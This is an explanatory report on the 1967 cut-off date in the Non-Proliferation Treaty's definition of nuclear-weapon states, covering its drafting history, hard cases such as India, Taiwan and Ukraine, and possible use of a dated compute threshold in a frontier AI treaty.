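# Treaty cut-off dates that fix classes of states: the 1967 line in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its use for AI

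## How a treaty can divide states into classes

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968, entered into force on 5 March 1970 and now has about 190 parties, nearly every state in the world. The treaty divides its parties into two classes with different duties. Nuclear-weapon states are those that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and non-nuclear-weapon states are all the others. That date is a cut-off date, meaning a date by which a state must have met a condition to belong to a class.

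Five states met the condition. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, the United States first tested in 1945, the Soviet Union (whose place Russia later took) in 1949, the United Kingdom in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. India, Pakistan and North Korea first tested after the 1967 cut-off, in 1974, 1998 and 2006. No later tester can join the five unless the parties amend the treaty. After the Indian and Pakistani tests of May 1998, the UN Security Council recalled in resolution 1172 that neither country could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT.

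A state can therefore have nuclear weapons without being a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. Nine states have nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*, and four of them are not nuclear-weapon states in this legal sense. South Africa secretly built six devices, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet weapons on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up, and they also joined as non-nuclear-weapon states. France and China did not join until 1992, but they joined as nuclear-weapon states because they had carried out tests in the 1960s.

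### The bargain, article by article

The *Text of the Treaty* that the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) keeps online has eleven articles, five of which set out the bargain between the classes of states.

Under Article I, a nuclear-weapon state may not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, including allies and other nuclear-weapon states. It also may not help or encourage a non-nuclear-weapon state to get its own weapons. This second ban covers only help to non-nuclear-weapon states, so the article does not prohibit one nuclear-weapon state from helping another design a better warhead.

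Under Article II, a non-nuclear-weapon state may not receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons or "other nuclear explosive devices", or seek help in making them. The second term means that a state cannot avoid the ban by saying its device is for civilian work, such as digging canals.

Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection, on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear technology and guard against its military use, runs that system. The nuclear-weapon states have no such duty. The article also bars every party, in either class, from providing nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the material comes under safeguards.

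Article IV is part of what the non-nuclear-weapon states get in return. All parties keep an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and all promise to help one another do so. They must exercise this right in conformity with Articles I and II, but a state can still run reactors and train nuclear engineers, and so come much closer to a bomb, without breaking the treaty. The Arms Control Association cites an IAEA assessment that nearly 30 states could develop nuclear weapons.

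The rest of what the non-nuclear-weapon states get in return is Article VI, in which each party undertakes to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament. Only five of the parties, the nuclear-weapon states, have declared arsenals to negotiate away.

| Article | Duty | Nuclear-weapon states | Non-nuclear-weapon states |
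|---|---|---|---|
| I | Do not transfer nuclear weapons, or help a non-nuclear-weapon state to get them | Yes | No |
| II | Do not make, receive or acquire nuclear weapons | No | Yes |
| III, paragraph 1 | Accept IAEA safeguards on all peaceful nuclear material | No | Yes |
| III, paragraph 2 | Do not supply a non-nuclear-weapon state without safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| IV | Help with the peaceful use of nuclear energy | Yes | Yes |
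| VI | Negotiate in good faith on disarmament | Yes | Yes |

The five nuclear-weapon states may go on making nuclear weapons because the ban in Article II applies only to the other parties, though the treaty never grants the five a right to these weapons. This exemption makes them a privileged class, meaning the states that a tiered agreement allows to do or decide what other parties may not. The duties are also unequally precise. A non-nuclear-weapon state makes a flat promise not to acquire the weapons, which inspectors can check each year, while the disarmament duty in Article VI sets neither a deadline nor a number of warheads. China called the treaty discriminatory in 1968 and refused to sign, and India has made the same objection ever since.

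The bargain binds only states that choose to stay in it. Under Article X, a party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003, but the legality of the withdrawal is still disputed, so counts of the treaty's membership differ by one. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) lists 191 parties, including North Korea, while the Arms Control Association counts 190. In October 2026 Iran, under American attack, was also weighing whether to leave, according to Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026).

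### Horizontal and vertical proliferation

Specialists use "proliferation" in two senses. Horizontal proliferation is the spread of weapons to more states. Vertical proliferation is the growth, in number or quality, of arsenals in states that already have them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Nonproliferation* bases its definition on the improvement of existing stockpiles. In Project Syndicate's *The Other Proliferation*, Richard Haass applies the term to Chinese, Russian and American efforts to upgrade their forces, and suggests that this may be the more dangerous kind.

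A treaty can close a class to new members while leaving existing members almost free to build weapons. Articles I to III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty address horizontal proliferation, and only Article VI addresses vertical proliferation. The testing record suggests that Article VI did little to restrain the five in its first decades. The Arms Control Association counts 2,056 nuclear tests, of which the five carried out more than 1,200 after the cut-off date. The number of tests does not measure the size of arsenals, but most of the tests served to develop weapons or study their effects.

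### Four ways to sort states

The NPT's cut-off date is one of several ways to divide states into classes, and the choice of method matters most to a state that wants to join the privileged class.

The most direct method is to name the members of a class in the treaty's text. The best-known example is Article 23 of the Charter of the United Nations, which lists five permanent members of the Security Council, the body with primary responsibility for international peace. Article 27 gives each of the five a veto over the Council's substantive decisions. The list still names the "Republic of China" and the "Union of Soviet Socialist Republics", although the government in Beijing took over the Chinese seat in 1971 and Russia the Soviet one in 1991. Successors can inherit a permanent seat, but the number of these seats has stayed at five. Adding a sixth would require an amendment ratified by two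 thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members, whose privilege it would dilute. UN members enlarged the Council from eleven seats to fifteen in 1965, but all four new seats went to elected members, who serve two years and have no veto.

The permanent members of the UN Security Council and the NPT's nuclear-weapon states have been the same five countries since 1971, as Nate Barksdale points out in an article for History.com. The UN Charter lists its five by name, while the NPT names no country in its definition and instead uses a dated test, a condition that had to be met by a cut-off date. If the date in such a test has passed before the text becomes public, states that have not already qualified never can, and the class is as closed as a named list. A future date gives them time to qualify and a reason to hurry.

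Under a standing criterion, a state can start or stop meeting the condition at any time. The IAEA uses one to fill part of its 35-member Board of Governors. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", and then the most advanced member in any of eight world regions that the ten leave out. The agency's full membership elects the remaining 22. In principle, a state can join the designated group as its nuclear technology advances, or drop out as it falls behind. China entered the group in 1984, the year it joined the agency. In *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, a history of the Board's composition, Mayhew (2026) shows that the Board unanimously backed an amendment to make room for China without discussion, even though members had by then argued for seven years, without result, over seats for Africa and for the Middle East and South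 Asia.

The problem with a standing criterion is that someone has to judge which states meet it. The IAEA's statute contains no measure of "most advanced". During the drafting in 1956, Egypt argued that countries claiming nuclear superiority should have to prove it. In 1982 Spain proposed using nuclear generating capacity at the end of the previous year, but the proposal failed. In 1988 a working group tried six ways of allocating the seats, including by population, research capability and financial contribution, and concluded that relying on any single factor was futile. So the outgoing Board still makes the judgement, and its designated members have an interest in the result. Iran has complained since 2015 of a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership".

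The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 has 58 parties, but only 29 of them, the Consultative Parties, take part in decisions. Twelve have that status automatically as original signatories. A state that joins later qualifies only "during such time as" it conducts substantial scientific research in Antarctica (treaty text quoted in the Antarctican Society's *Membership growth in the Antarctic Treaty*). Seventeen states have gained the status this way, whereas the NPT's privileged class has admitted nobody. But admission also requires consensus among the existing Consultative Parties. *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty* (Ferrada, 2026) recounts how Belarus, Canada and Türkiye all applied in May 2026 and all failed. Russia questioned whether Canada did enough research, given that it has no dedicated Antarctic infrastructure. Belarus also faced questions about its science,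 but its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a Consultative Party, had already made agreement unlikely. In Ferrada's view, political judgement acts as a filter on the scientific criteria. A veto over applicants can therefore make a class with a standing criterion nearly as closed as a fixed list, and make admission harder to predict.

The remaining method is to distinguish only between parties and non-parties, with no privileged class inside the treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the general obligations fall on "Each State Party", and a party that owns chemical weapons must destroy them, however early it acquired them. This is a common ceiling, a limit on capability that applies equally to every party, here set at zero. The convention also restricts trade in certain chemicals with states that have not joined, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons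 Convention (CWC) at a Glance*. Any state can end its exclusion by joining, and it then has the same duties as every other party. This method is the most open of the four to newcomers, but it also requires the most from states already ahead, because they must give up their lead.

### Frontier AI and the question of a date

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. General-purpose systems can write, program and answer questions across many subjects, unlike software that does one job, such as reading X-rays. Developers train such a system by running a model, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, on an enormous body of data and correcting the numbers little by little to improve the output. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. For language models, a common rule of thumb is six operations per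 parameter per token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers can estimate this figure before training begins, which makes it attractive as a legal threshold, but it is only a rough proxy for what the finished system can do.

A cut-off for AI would be harder to define than the NPT's. A nuclear explosion either happened by a given day or did not, and the five states that qualified under the NPT had government weapons programmes. Training compute is a continuous quantity, so drafters would have to choose an amount as well as a date, and better methods can later produce the same ability with less compute. Companies, rather than governments, have trained most of the leading AI systems, so drafters would also have to decide which state to credit with each system.

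Governments negotiating over frontier AI could still reserve certain rights, such as training the largest systems or sitting on the body that licenses them, for states that had reached a given level by a given date. Such a rule might fix today's hierarchy in law and give the states below the line good reason to stay out of the treaty. It might also calm a race, because states that could no longer gain the status by hurrying would have one less reason to hurry. The NPT has divided states by a date for more than half a century, so its record offers some evidence about both effects.

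## What the 1967 clause says and how it sorts states

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state in one sentence of Article IX, which otherwise deals with signature, ratification and entry into force. In the treaty text on UNODA's site, the term covers any state that "has manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device", provided it did so "prior to 1 January 1967". The definition applies for "the purposes of this Treaty", so it determines which duties a state has under the NPT, not whether that state is a nuclear power in the ordinary sense.

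Shaker (1980), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, finds three conditions in the clause: a state must have made a nuclear explosive, exploded one, and done both before the cut-off date. Mohamed Shaker was in the Egyptian delegation to the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee (ENDC), the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty under American and Soviet co-chairmen.

The definition requires a state to have manufactured the device as well as exploded it, which excludes a state that only set off an ally's bomb. That possibility was more realistic in the 1960s than it sounds now, since NATO governments had spent years planning a jointly owned nuclear force. The phrase "other nuclear explosive device" broadens the ban in Article II, but in the definition it broadens the class of nuclear-weapon states. A state that had blasted out a harbour with its own nuclear charge in 1966 would have qualified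 just as well as one that had tested a warhead.

The treaty does not define "nuclear weapon". The United States told the ENDC in March 1966 that the text would need a definition but that it could wait. West Germany supplied its own when it signed in 1969. According to *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2003), the US government's list of parties, West Germany took the term to mean devices designed to release a large amount of nuclear energy within microseconds, uncontrollably and with shock waves. The lack of a definition has caused no problems in sorting states, because nobody disputes that the devices the five states exploded were nuclear.

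The definition also does not depend on the size or quality of a state's arsenal. China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964 and its first thermonuclear device, a far more powerful type, on 17 June 1967, according to NTI's *China Nuclear Overview*. The second test came five and a half months after the cut-off date and did not change China's class.

A state also keeps its status if it gives up its weapons. Japan's representative at the UN said that the distinction between the classes would disappear only once all states had eliminated their nuclear weapons. Under a literal reading of the clause, the distinction would remain even then, because a state such as Britain would still have exploded a device before 1967.

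### Why an explosion makes a usable test

Other governments can detect a nuclear explosion without the tester's help. An atmospheric blast spreads radioactive debris that foreign laboratories can collect, an underground one registers on distant seismometers, and governments often announce their tests. Whether a state has exploded a device is also a yes-or-no question, so nobody has to decide whether its programme is advanced enough, a judgement that has caused the IAEA's Board much trouble.

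D. G. Brennan of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, argued in April 1967 that a rival criterion was best: a national decision to make or otherwise possess a nuclear explosive, as Shaker records in a note. Brennan's criterion is probably a better guide to a government's intentions, but the evidence for such a decision is in cabinet papers and secret budgets, which a government with something to hide is very unlikely to disclose.

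Because the clause requires an explosion, a state that has built a bomb but never exploded one does not count as a nuclear-weapon state. Brazil's delegation pointed out in Geneva, while arguing for a right to peaceful nuclear explosives, that states could already make nuclear weapons without exploding any. The uranium bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima supports this point, since its design had not been tested first.

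A non-nuclear-weapon state breaks Article II as soon as it makes a nuclear weapon, but to join the privileged class of nuclear-weapon states, a state had to make and explode one before 1 January 1967. A government that had built a bomb but not tested it by then would have been classed as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

The clause puts states on the way to a bomb in the same class as states that have never built a reactor. Near the end of the negotiations, American officials warned that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" inside the treaty, then withdraw and quickly arm itself, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). Alva Myrdal, who represented Sweden at the ENDC, had wanted negotiators to address such differences. She counted four kinds of state: the nuclear superpowers, other powers with some nuclear weapons, states with the potential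 to make them, and states definitely without them. She doubted that one treaty could cover all four, and the drafters settled for two classes.

### A secret test before the date

Shaker points out a loophole in the wording. If a state had made and exploded a device before 1967 without anyone detecting the blast or recognizing it as nuclear, it could reveal the test years later and qualify as a nuclear-weapon state, because the definition doesn't require that anyone knew of the explosion at the time. One delegate at the talks noticed the same thing, and remarked that the clause limited the class to five powers because only they were known to have exploded a device by then.

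Shaker calls the loophole hypothetical, and it has become more so over time. A claimant would need to prove an explosion that American and Soviet monitors had both missed while watching for foreign tests. If it had already joined as a non-nuclear-weapon state, it would also have to explain why it had accepted the wrong class. Still, the treaty names no court or committee to rule on such a claim. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union (now Russia) would probably have been the first to deal with it, because they are the depositaries, the governments that receive each state's documents of ratification or accession.

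A named list of states would have avoided the problem. The loophole is narrow, though, because a secret test after the date does not make a state a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, even if the state can prove the test happened.

### No third category

The treaty never defines a non-nuclear-weapon state, so the term covers every state that doesn't meet the definition of a nuclear-weapon state. The American delegation took the wording from an Indian suggestion. India's representative had objected to the older label "non-nuclear states" because some countries had large civilian nuclear programmes but had chosen not to make weapons. The new label originally reflected that choice, but Article IX made it depend on dates, and it now applies to India even though India has nuclear weapons.

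Adrian Fisher, deputy director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, confirmed at US Senate hearings on the treaty that the definition would exclude any nation that acquired a nuclear capability after the cut-off date.

Shaker considers what would happen if a later nuclear power wanted to join the treaty. Article IX lets any state accede by depositing a document with a depositary, so the newcomer would become a party unless the depositaries refused to take it. On a strict reading, it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, because no third category exists. It would then have nuclear weapons and a duty under Article II not to make any. Shaker suggests that the newcomer might freeze its production or persuade the parties to rewrite the definition to include it. The parties might also amend the treaty to allow explosives for peaceful purposes, but this would help only a state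 content to call its devices peaceful. Shaker finds all of this far-fetched, and India's conduct after its first explosion in 1974 seemed to support that view.

The freeze option depends on a gap in Article II, which bans acquiring nuclear weapons but does not mention keeping those that a state already has. On a very literal reading, a state that built weapons after the cut-off could argue that it may stop production, join the treaty and keep its stockpile. Indonesia, in a declaration attached to its 1979 ratification, instead described the duty as one not to "receive, possess or manufacture" the weapons. The literal reading also fits badly with the treaty's purpose, and South Africa, which had built its own bombs, dismantled them before joining.

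The classification also covers states that never joined the treaty. Israel, India and Pakistan have no duties under Article II, but they still count as non-nuclear-weapon states when parties deal with them. Article I therefore forbids the five nuclear-weapon states to help them build weapons, and Article III requires safeguards on nuclear material and equipment that parties supply to them for peaceful use. According to Shaker, a nuclear power that the treaty does not class as a nuclear-weapon state could not qualify under the US Atomic Energy Act for help in designing and making atomic weapons. Only Britain had received such help when he wrote.

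Before 1992 France was outside the treaty but still met its definition of a nuclear-weapon state, so the ban on helping non-nuclear-weapon states acquire weapons did not cover help to France.

### The clause applied to hard cases

The table shows how the clause applies to states whose position has raised a question. The years of joining come from *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, a record of the parties in the Dutch government's Treaty Database.

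| State | Weapon made | Device exploded | First explosion | Joined the NPT | Class under the NPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Yes | Yes | 1960 | 1992 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| China | Yes | Yes | 1964 | 1992 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| Russia | Yes, as the Soviet Union | Yes, as the Soviet Union | 1949 | 1970 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| Israel | Yes, but never acknowledged | None acknowledged | None known | No | Non-nuclear-weapon state |
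| India | Yes | Yes | 1974 | No | Non-nuclear-weapon state |
| Pakistan | Yes | Yes | 1998 | No | Non-nuclear-weapon state |
| North Korea | Yes | Yes | 2006 | 1985; withdrawal disputed | Non-nuclear-weapon state |
| South Africa | Yes, later dismantled | No | None | 1991 | Non-nuclear-weapon state |
| Belarus | No; held Soviet warheads | No | None | 1993 | Non-nuclear-weapon state |
| Kazakhstan | No; held Soviet warheads | No; Soviet tests on its soil | None of its own | 1994 | Non-nuclear-weapon state |
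| Ukraine | No; held Soviet warheads | No | None | 1994 | Non-nuclear-weapon state |

The 1967 deadline applied to exploding a nuclear device, not to joining the treaty, so a government that had met it could denounce the treaty and build weapons for years and still join as a nuclear-weapon state. France and China both stayed out for more than two decades. China acceded on 9 March 1992 and France on 3 August that year. (The American list gives 17 March for China, but it records only deposits made in Washington, and states could also deposit their papers in London or Moscow.)

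China raised a further question because two governments claimed to represent it. The Republic of China, which had controlled only Taiwan and some smaller islands since losing the civil war in 1949, still held the Chinese seat at the UN. It signed the NPT in China's name on 1 July 1968 and ratified it on 27 January 1970. The rival government in Beijing had carried out the 1964 test. The definition refers to a "State", not a government, so if both governments spoke for one state, it was unclear whether Beijing's test also counted as the Republic of China's.

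According to Bullard, a senior fellow at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Taiwan's leaders reasoned that China had exploded a nuclear weapon, that they represented China, and that the treaty's constraints on other states therefore did not apply to them. On this theory, Taiwan could have claimed a right to build a bomb because its enemy, the government in Beijing, had tested one. Bullard calls this a "strange reasoning process" and names no official or document for it, so the account needs some caution. The reasoning still matters because Taiwan went on to run a covert weapons programme.

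According to Bullard, the fiction ended when the UN gave China's seat to Beijing in October 1971. IAEA inspectors found discrepancies in Taiwan's nuclear activities in 1976 and 1977, and the agency and Washington pressured Taiwan into abandoning the programme. When Beijing acceded to the treaty in 1992, it declared Taipei's signature and ratification "illegal and null and void". The American list still records that the authorities on Taiwan promise to abide by the treaty and that the United States considers them bound by it.

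Israel and India fall outside the definition for different reasons. Israel probably assembled its first devices around the war of June 1967. If so, it missed the date even for manufacture, and it has never acknowledged a test. Building a bomb a year earlier without testing it would not have qualified Israel either. India exploded a device on 18 May 1974 and so met every requirement except the date. It called the device "peaceful", but the definition covers peaceful explosives too.

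South Africa is the closest example of how the clause treats an untested arsenal, since it never exploded any of the six devices it dismantled. Even a test would not have made it a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, because it built the devices in the 1970s and 1980s, after the cut-off.

The American and Dutch lists both record South Africa's accession on 10 July 1991. *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999), by the former senior Soviet arms control diplomat Roland Timerbaev, mistakenly gives 1990. On 28 June 1991, President Bush welcomed the decision to accede in his *Statement on South Africa's Accession to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1991), which would make little sense if South Africa had joined the year before. Its safeguards agreement with the IAEA followed on 16 September 1991 (South African History Online, *SA signs Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*,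 2011).

The definition has no rule for what happens when a nuclear-weapon state breaks up, as the Soviet Union did. In January 1992, Russia informed Washington that it would continue to exercise Soviet rights and duties under the treaty "as a nuclear-weapon state". Other governments accepted this, and Russia took over the Soviet Union's status under the treaty along with its seat on the Security Council. Yet the Soviet Union had conducted 456 nuclear tests between 1949 and 1989 at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, according to The Times of Central Asia. Kazakhstan inherited the contaminated ground, sent the warheads to Russia and joined the treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

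Ukraine contested its category more strongly. A Ukrainian paper on the treaty, now in the National Security Archive's collection, argued that under the NPT's provisions the country "cannot be defined as either nuclear or non-nuclear state" while it was joining. The paper called Ukraine a "de facto successor" to the weapons on its territory, although Moscow kept operational control of them. Shaker's missing third category had become a practical problem. Ukraine had not made or exploded a device as an independent state before 1967. It also had not acquired its weapons in any of the ways the drafters of Article II had in mind, since the weapons were already on its territory when it became independent.

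Ukraine's parliament went further in its resolution (reproduced by the Berlin research group BITS) ratifying the START I arms reduction treaty. It declared the nuclear warheads Ukrainian state property and rejected Article V of the Lisbon Protocol, the 1992 agreement in which Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had promised to join the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states. The ownership claim was as much a bargaining position as a legal theory, and it could not have met the NPT's definition of a nuclear-weapon state, which depends on making and exploding a device. According to *Ukraine accedes (finally) to NPT; opens way to START reductions*, a report in *Arms Control Today*, the parliament voted 301 to 8 on 16 November 1994 to join as a non-nuclear-weapon state after all.

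Ukraine acceded to the treaty on 5 December 1994, while nuclear warheads were still on its soil. Three days later, Lord Kennet asked the British government whether any problem remained, given those weapons and Ukraine's claim to own them. Britain was a depositary of the treaty, so its view carried some weight. The government replied in two sentences that no problem remained and that Ukraine had acceded on 5 December, according to Hansard (1994), the record of the British Parliament.

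## Why the drafters chose a date already past

The definition of a nuclear-weapon state took two years to write. For most of that time, it had either a blank for the date or no date at all. The United States and the Soviet Union proposed the versions below, which Shaker sets out.

| Text | Name for the privileged class | Test | Cut-off date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US draft, 17 August 1965 | Nuclear state | Possesses "independent power to use nuclear weapons" | Left blank |
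| Soviet draft, 24 September 1965 | Party possessing nuclear weapons | Possession, with no definition | None |
| US amendment, 21 March 1966 | Nuclear-weapon state | Controls nuclear weapons | Left blank |
| Identical US and Soviet drafts, 24 August 1967 | Nuclear-weapon state | Made and exploded a nuclear device | 1 January 1967 |

### From "independent power" to an explosion

The phrase "independent power" in the first American draft came from a dispute about NATO's planned joint nuclear force. The United States would have kept a veto over the force's use, so an ally in it would have had a share in nuclear weapons but no independent power to fire them, and would still have counted as a non-nuclear state. The wording let the United States promise not to create new nuclear powers without giving up the plan. The Americans treated the date as secondary and left it for later.

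The Soviet Union wanted above all to keep West Germany away from nuclear weapons. Five weeks later, it answered with a draft that sorted parties by whether they possessed such weapons. The draft gave no definition and no date. Read literally, it made a state's class depend on whether it had nuclear weapons when it joined.

At the ENDC on 5 July 1966, Britain's representative objected to the word "possessing" on two grounds. One was that without a base date, a state might delay ratifying the treaty until it had built its own weapons. It would have no duty to abstain before ratifying, so it could build a bomb and then join as a possessor while complying with the text.

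The British also argued that a state merely looking after another country's warheads might be said to "possess" them, which would make it a nuclear power under the treaty. This mattered in 1966 because the United States kept warheads in allied countries, including West Germany. On a loose reading, the Soviet wording could have made West Germany a nuclear power, when it was the country Moscow most wanted to exclude.

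The American texts left a blank for a date, so the first British objection did not apply to them, at least on paper. But the negotiators still had to choose the date. If they had chosen one two years ahead, a state close to having a bomb could have delayed ratifying the treaty and used the two years to finish building it.

By then the Americans had revised their draft. Their amendment of March 1966 replaced "independent power to use" with "controlling", and "nuclear state" with "nuclear-weapon state". India had prompted the new label. Its representative had objected to "non-nuclear" on 12 August 1965, five days before the first American draft appeared with the old label, and the American representative credited India when he introduced the change. India's objection concerned only the name and did not settle who would belong to the class or by when.

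Myrdal's doubts about a two-class treaty also date from these weeks. On 24 February 1966, a month before the American amendment, she set out her four kinds of state at the ENDC as a question to the other delegates. She does not seem to have tabled any text. Her question was a good one, but it would have been hard to turn into a definition. Defining a class of states with the potential to make nuclear weapons would have required a measure of that potential, revised regularly as reactors spread, whereas two classes separated by a single date needed no revision.

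The superpowers did the real bargaining in private, where they seem to have paid little attention to the definition. According to Timerbaev, Fisher proposed a compromise on 8 July 1966, three days after the British speech, that again referred to governments "not in possession of nuclear weapons". The wording has been translated from English into Russian and back, so it may not be exact. That summer Fisher and the Soviet delegate, Roshchin, argued instead about whether the treaty should also forbid transfers to groups of states, such as a NATO force.

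The drafters had a tentative answer by December 1966. *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration*, the agency's official history, reproduces the provisional texts of Articles I and II from that month. Under Article I, a nuclear-weapon state would not transfer nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever", which ruled out the joint force without naming it. The definition of a nuclear-weapon state therefore no longer had to rule it out. That is probably why the drafters could drop "independent power", "possessing" and "controlling" from the definition and use a historical event instead. Those terms all describe a relationship between a state and a weapon that lawyers can dispute.

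The date closed the class to newcomers, but the Americans kept one way in open for their allies. In April 1967 they gave Roshchin a set of interpretations. Under one of them, a new federated European state could succeed to the nuclear status of one of its members, such as Britain or France, if it controlled its own defence and the foreign policy bearing on its security. Roshchin replied only that unilateral interpretations would not bind the Soviet Union.

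On 24 August 1967, according to the United Nations, the two governments replaced their earlier drafts with identical but formally separate ones. These were the first drafts to define a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967.

The definition's position in the draft suggests a practical reason for it. It came directly after the rule for entry into force, under which the treaty would start only once it had been ratified by all the nuclear-weapon states that had signed it and by a number of other states still to be agreed. Amendments also needed the approval of every nuclear-weapon state among the parties. The drafters therefore had to know how many such states there could be, because if the class had stayed open, each new nuclear power that signed could have delayed the start of the treaty, and each one that joined could have blocked changes to it.

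Much of the rest of that draft changed before July 1968. It left the safeguards article blank, mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, and set no time limit, whereas the final treaty had an initial term of 25 years. The definition moved from Article VI to Article IX in January 1968 but otherwise stayed the same.

### Why 1 January 1967

The US Department of State's *Aide Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967) is the best evidence for why the drafters chose this date. The American government sent it to its embassies on the day the drafts appeared, for them to give to foreign governments. It explained that the definition was meant to secure the treaty's main purpose of preventing any increase in the number of nuclear-weapon states. It called 1 January 1967 "an appropriate date" because the UN General Assembly had adopted resolution 2149 late in 1966. That resolution urgently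 appealed to all states to refrain, until a treaty was concluded, from actions that would encourage proliferation or hamper an agreement.

Delegates were debating the appeal on 28 October 1966, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 1434th Meeting* (1966). The Assembly adopted it on 4 November by 110 votes to 1, with Albania against and Cuba abstaining. The United States and the Soviet Union had co-sponsored the text, and the eight non-aligned members of the ENDC, including India, had amended it. India therefore helped shape the appeal that the United States later used to justify the date that excluded India.

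On this account, the cut-off date had already passed when the treaty text appeared, but it fell eight weeks after almost every government had voted for a standstill. A state that tested in March 1967, for example, could hardly have complained that it had no warning. It could, however, have correctly objected that the resolution contained no cut-off date and did not mention two permanent classes of states.

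The State Department gave foreign governments this explanation while trying to win support for a finished draft, and it may have come up with the reason afterwards. The explanation also accounts only for the approximate time of the cut-off, not the exact day. Nothing in the resolution favours 1 January over 4 November, the day of the vote, or 24 August, the day the drafts were tabled. Shaker's account of the definition gives no reason for the exact day either. The most likely guess is that the drafters took the first round date after the vote. The new year also came just after the tentative agreement on Articles I and II, which may have made the date feel natural to both sides, but this is also a guess.

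Any cut-off date between China's first test in 1964 and India's in 1974 would have produced the same list of five states, provided that states behaved the same way whatever the date was. But a future date, unlike a past one, could have given states a reason to test before it.

### What a future date would have rewarded

The difference is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a state without nuclear weapons values the legal status of a nuclear-weapon state at 100, and building and exploding a device to gain that status would cost it 20 in the same units. The state races if the value of the status, multiplied by the chance of qualifying in time, exceeds the cost, which here means a chance above 0.2.

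| Rule | Chance of qualifying | Chance × value | Cost | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past date | 0 | 0 | 20 | Does not race |
| Future date, state close to a bomb | 0.5 | 50 | 20 | Races |
| Future date, state far from a bomb | 0.1 | 10 | 20 | Does not race |
| Treaty expected, late date thought likely | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 30 | 20 | Races |
| Treaty expected, early date thought likely | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 10 | 20 | Does not race |
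| No date, possession on joining is enough | 0.8 | 80 | 20 | Builds first, then ratifies |

A past date gives states no reason to race for the status, however valuable it is. The expected gain from racing is the value of the status multiplied by the chance that racing will secure it. With a past date that chance is zero, because nothing a state does now can change what it had done by then, so raising the value from 100 to 10,000 makes no difference. With a future date, a more valuable status gives states with a smaller chance of success a reason to race. At a value of 1,000, even the state far from a bomb would do so.

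The last row quantifies the British objection. The state in that row has the highest chance in the table because it faces no deadline. It only has to stay outside the treaty until it is ready, so the Soviet wording would have led states to delay joining more than to race.

Israel probably had its first nuclear devices by the middle of 1967. If the drafts of that August had set a future date, such as 1 January 1969, Israel would have needed only a test to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state, and it would have had sixteen months to carry one out. It might still have preferred secrecy, since a test would have done it serious diplomatic harm. Because the drafters chose a date already past, a new test could not qualify Israel, and it did not have to make this decision.

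The rows about an expected treaty are closest to what governments faced between August 1965 and August 1967, when a public American draft left the cut-off date blank. To benefit from rushing, a state must finish its device quickly, which the table gives a chance of 0.5, and the drafters must then choose a date late enough to include it. If the chance of the drafters doing so is 0.4, the state is indifferent between rushing and not rushing, so its decision depends on what it expects them to do. It gains nothing by rushing if it expects them to choose a date before its test, but it has good reason to rush if it expects them to recognise any state that has tested by the day they finish.

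China's case gives some support to the second expectation. The General Assembly called for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1961. China tested its first device three years later, while the treaty was still only a goal, and the drafters then chose a date that counted it as a nuclear-weapon state. China had wanted the bomb for its own security, not for a status that did not yet exist, so this was not a race in the model's sense. But another government could have concluded that a successful test changes negotiators' minds. The negotiators had an obvious motive to accommodate a state that had tested, because a nuclear power was unlikely to sign a treaty that classed it as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

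No further state tested during the two years when the date was left blank, but that doesn't show that the drafters prevented a test. Few countries were close to having a bomb, a test would have had serious drawbacks for any of them, and the status may have been worth less to them than it is in the model.

The model also leaves out the most common reason for building nuclear weapons, which is what a government hopes to gain from the weapons themselves. A past date removes only the reward for acquiring a bomb before the deadline. India exploded its device in 1974 knowing that the test could not change its class under the treaty.

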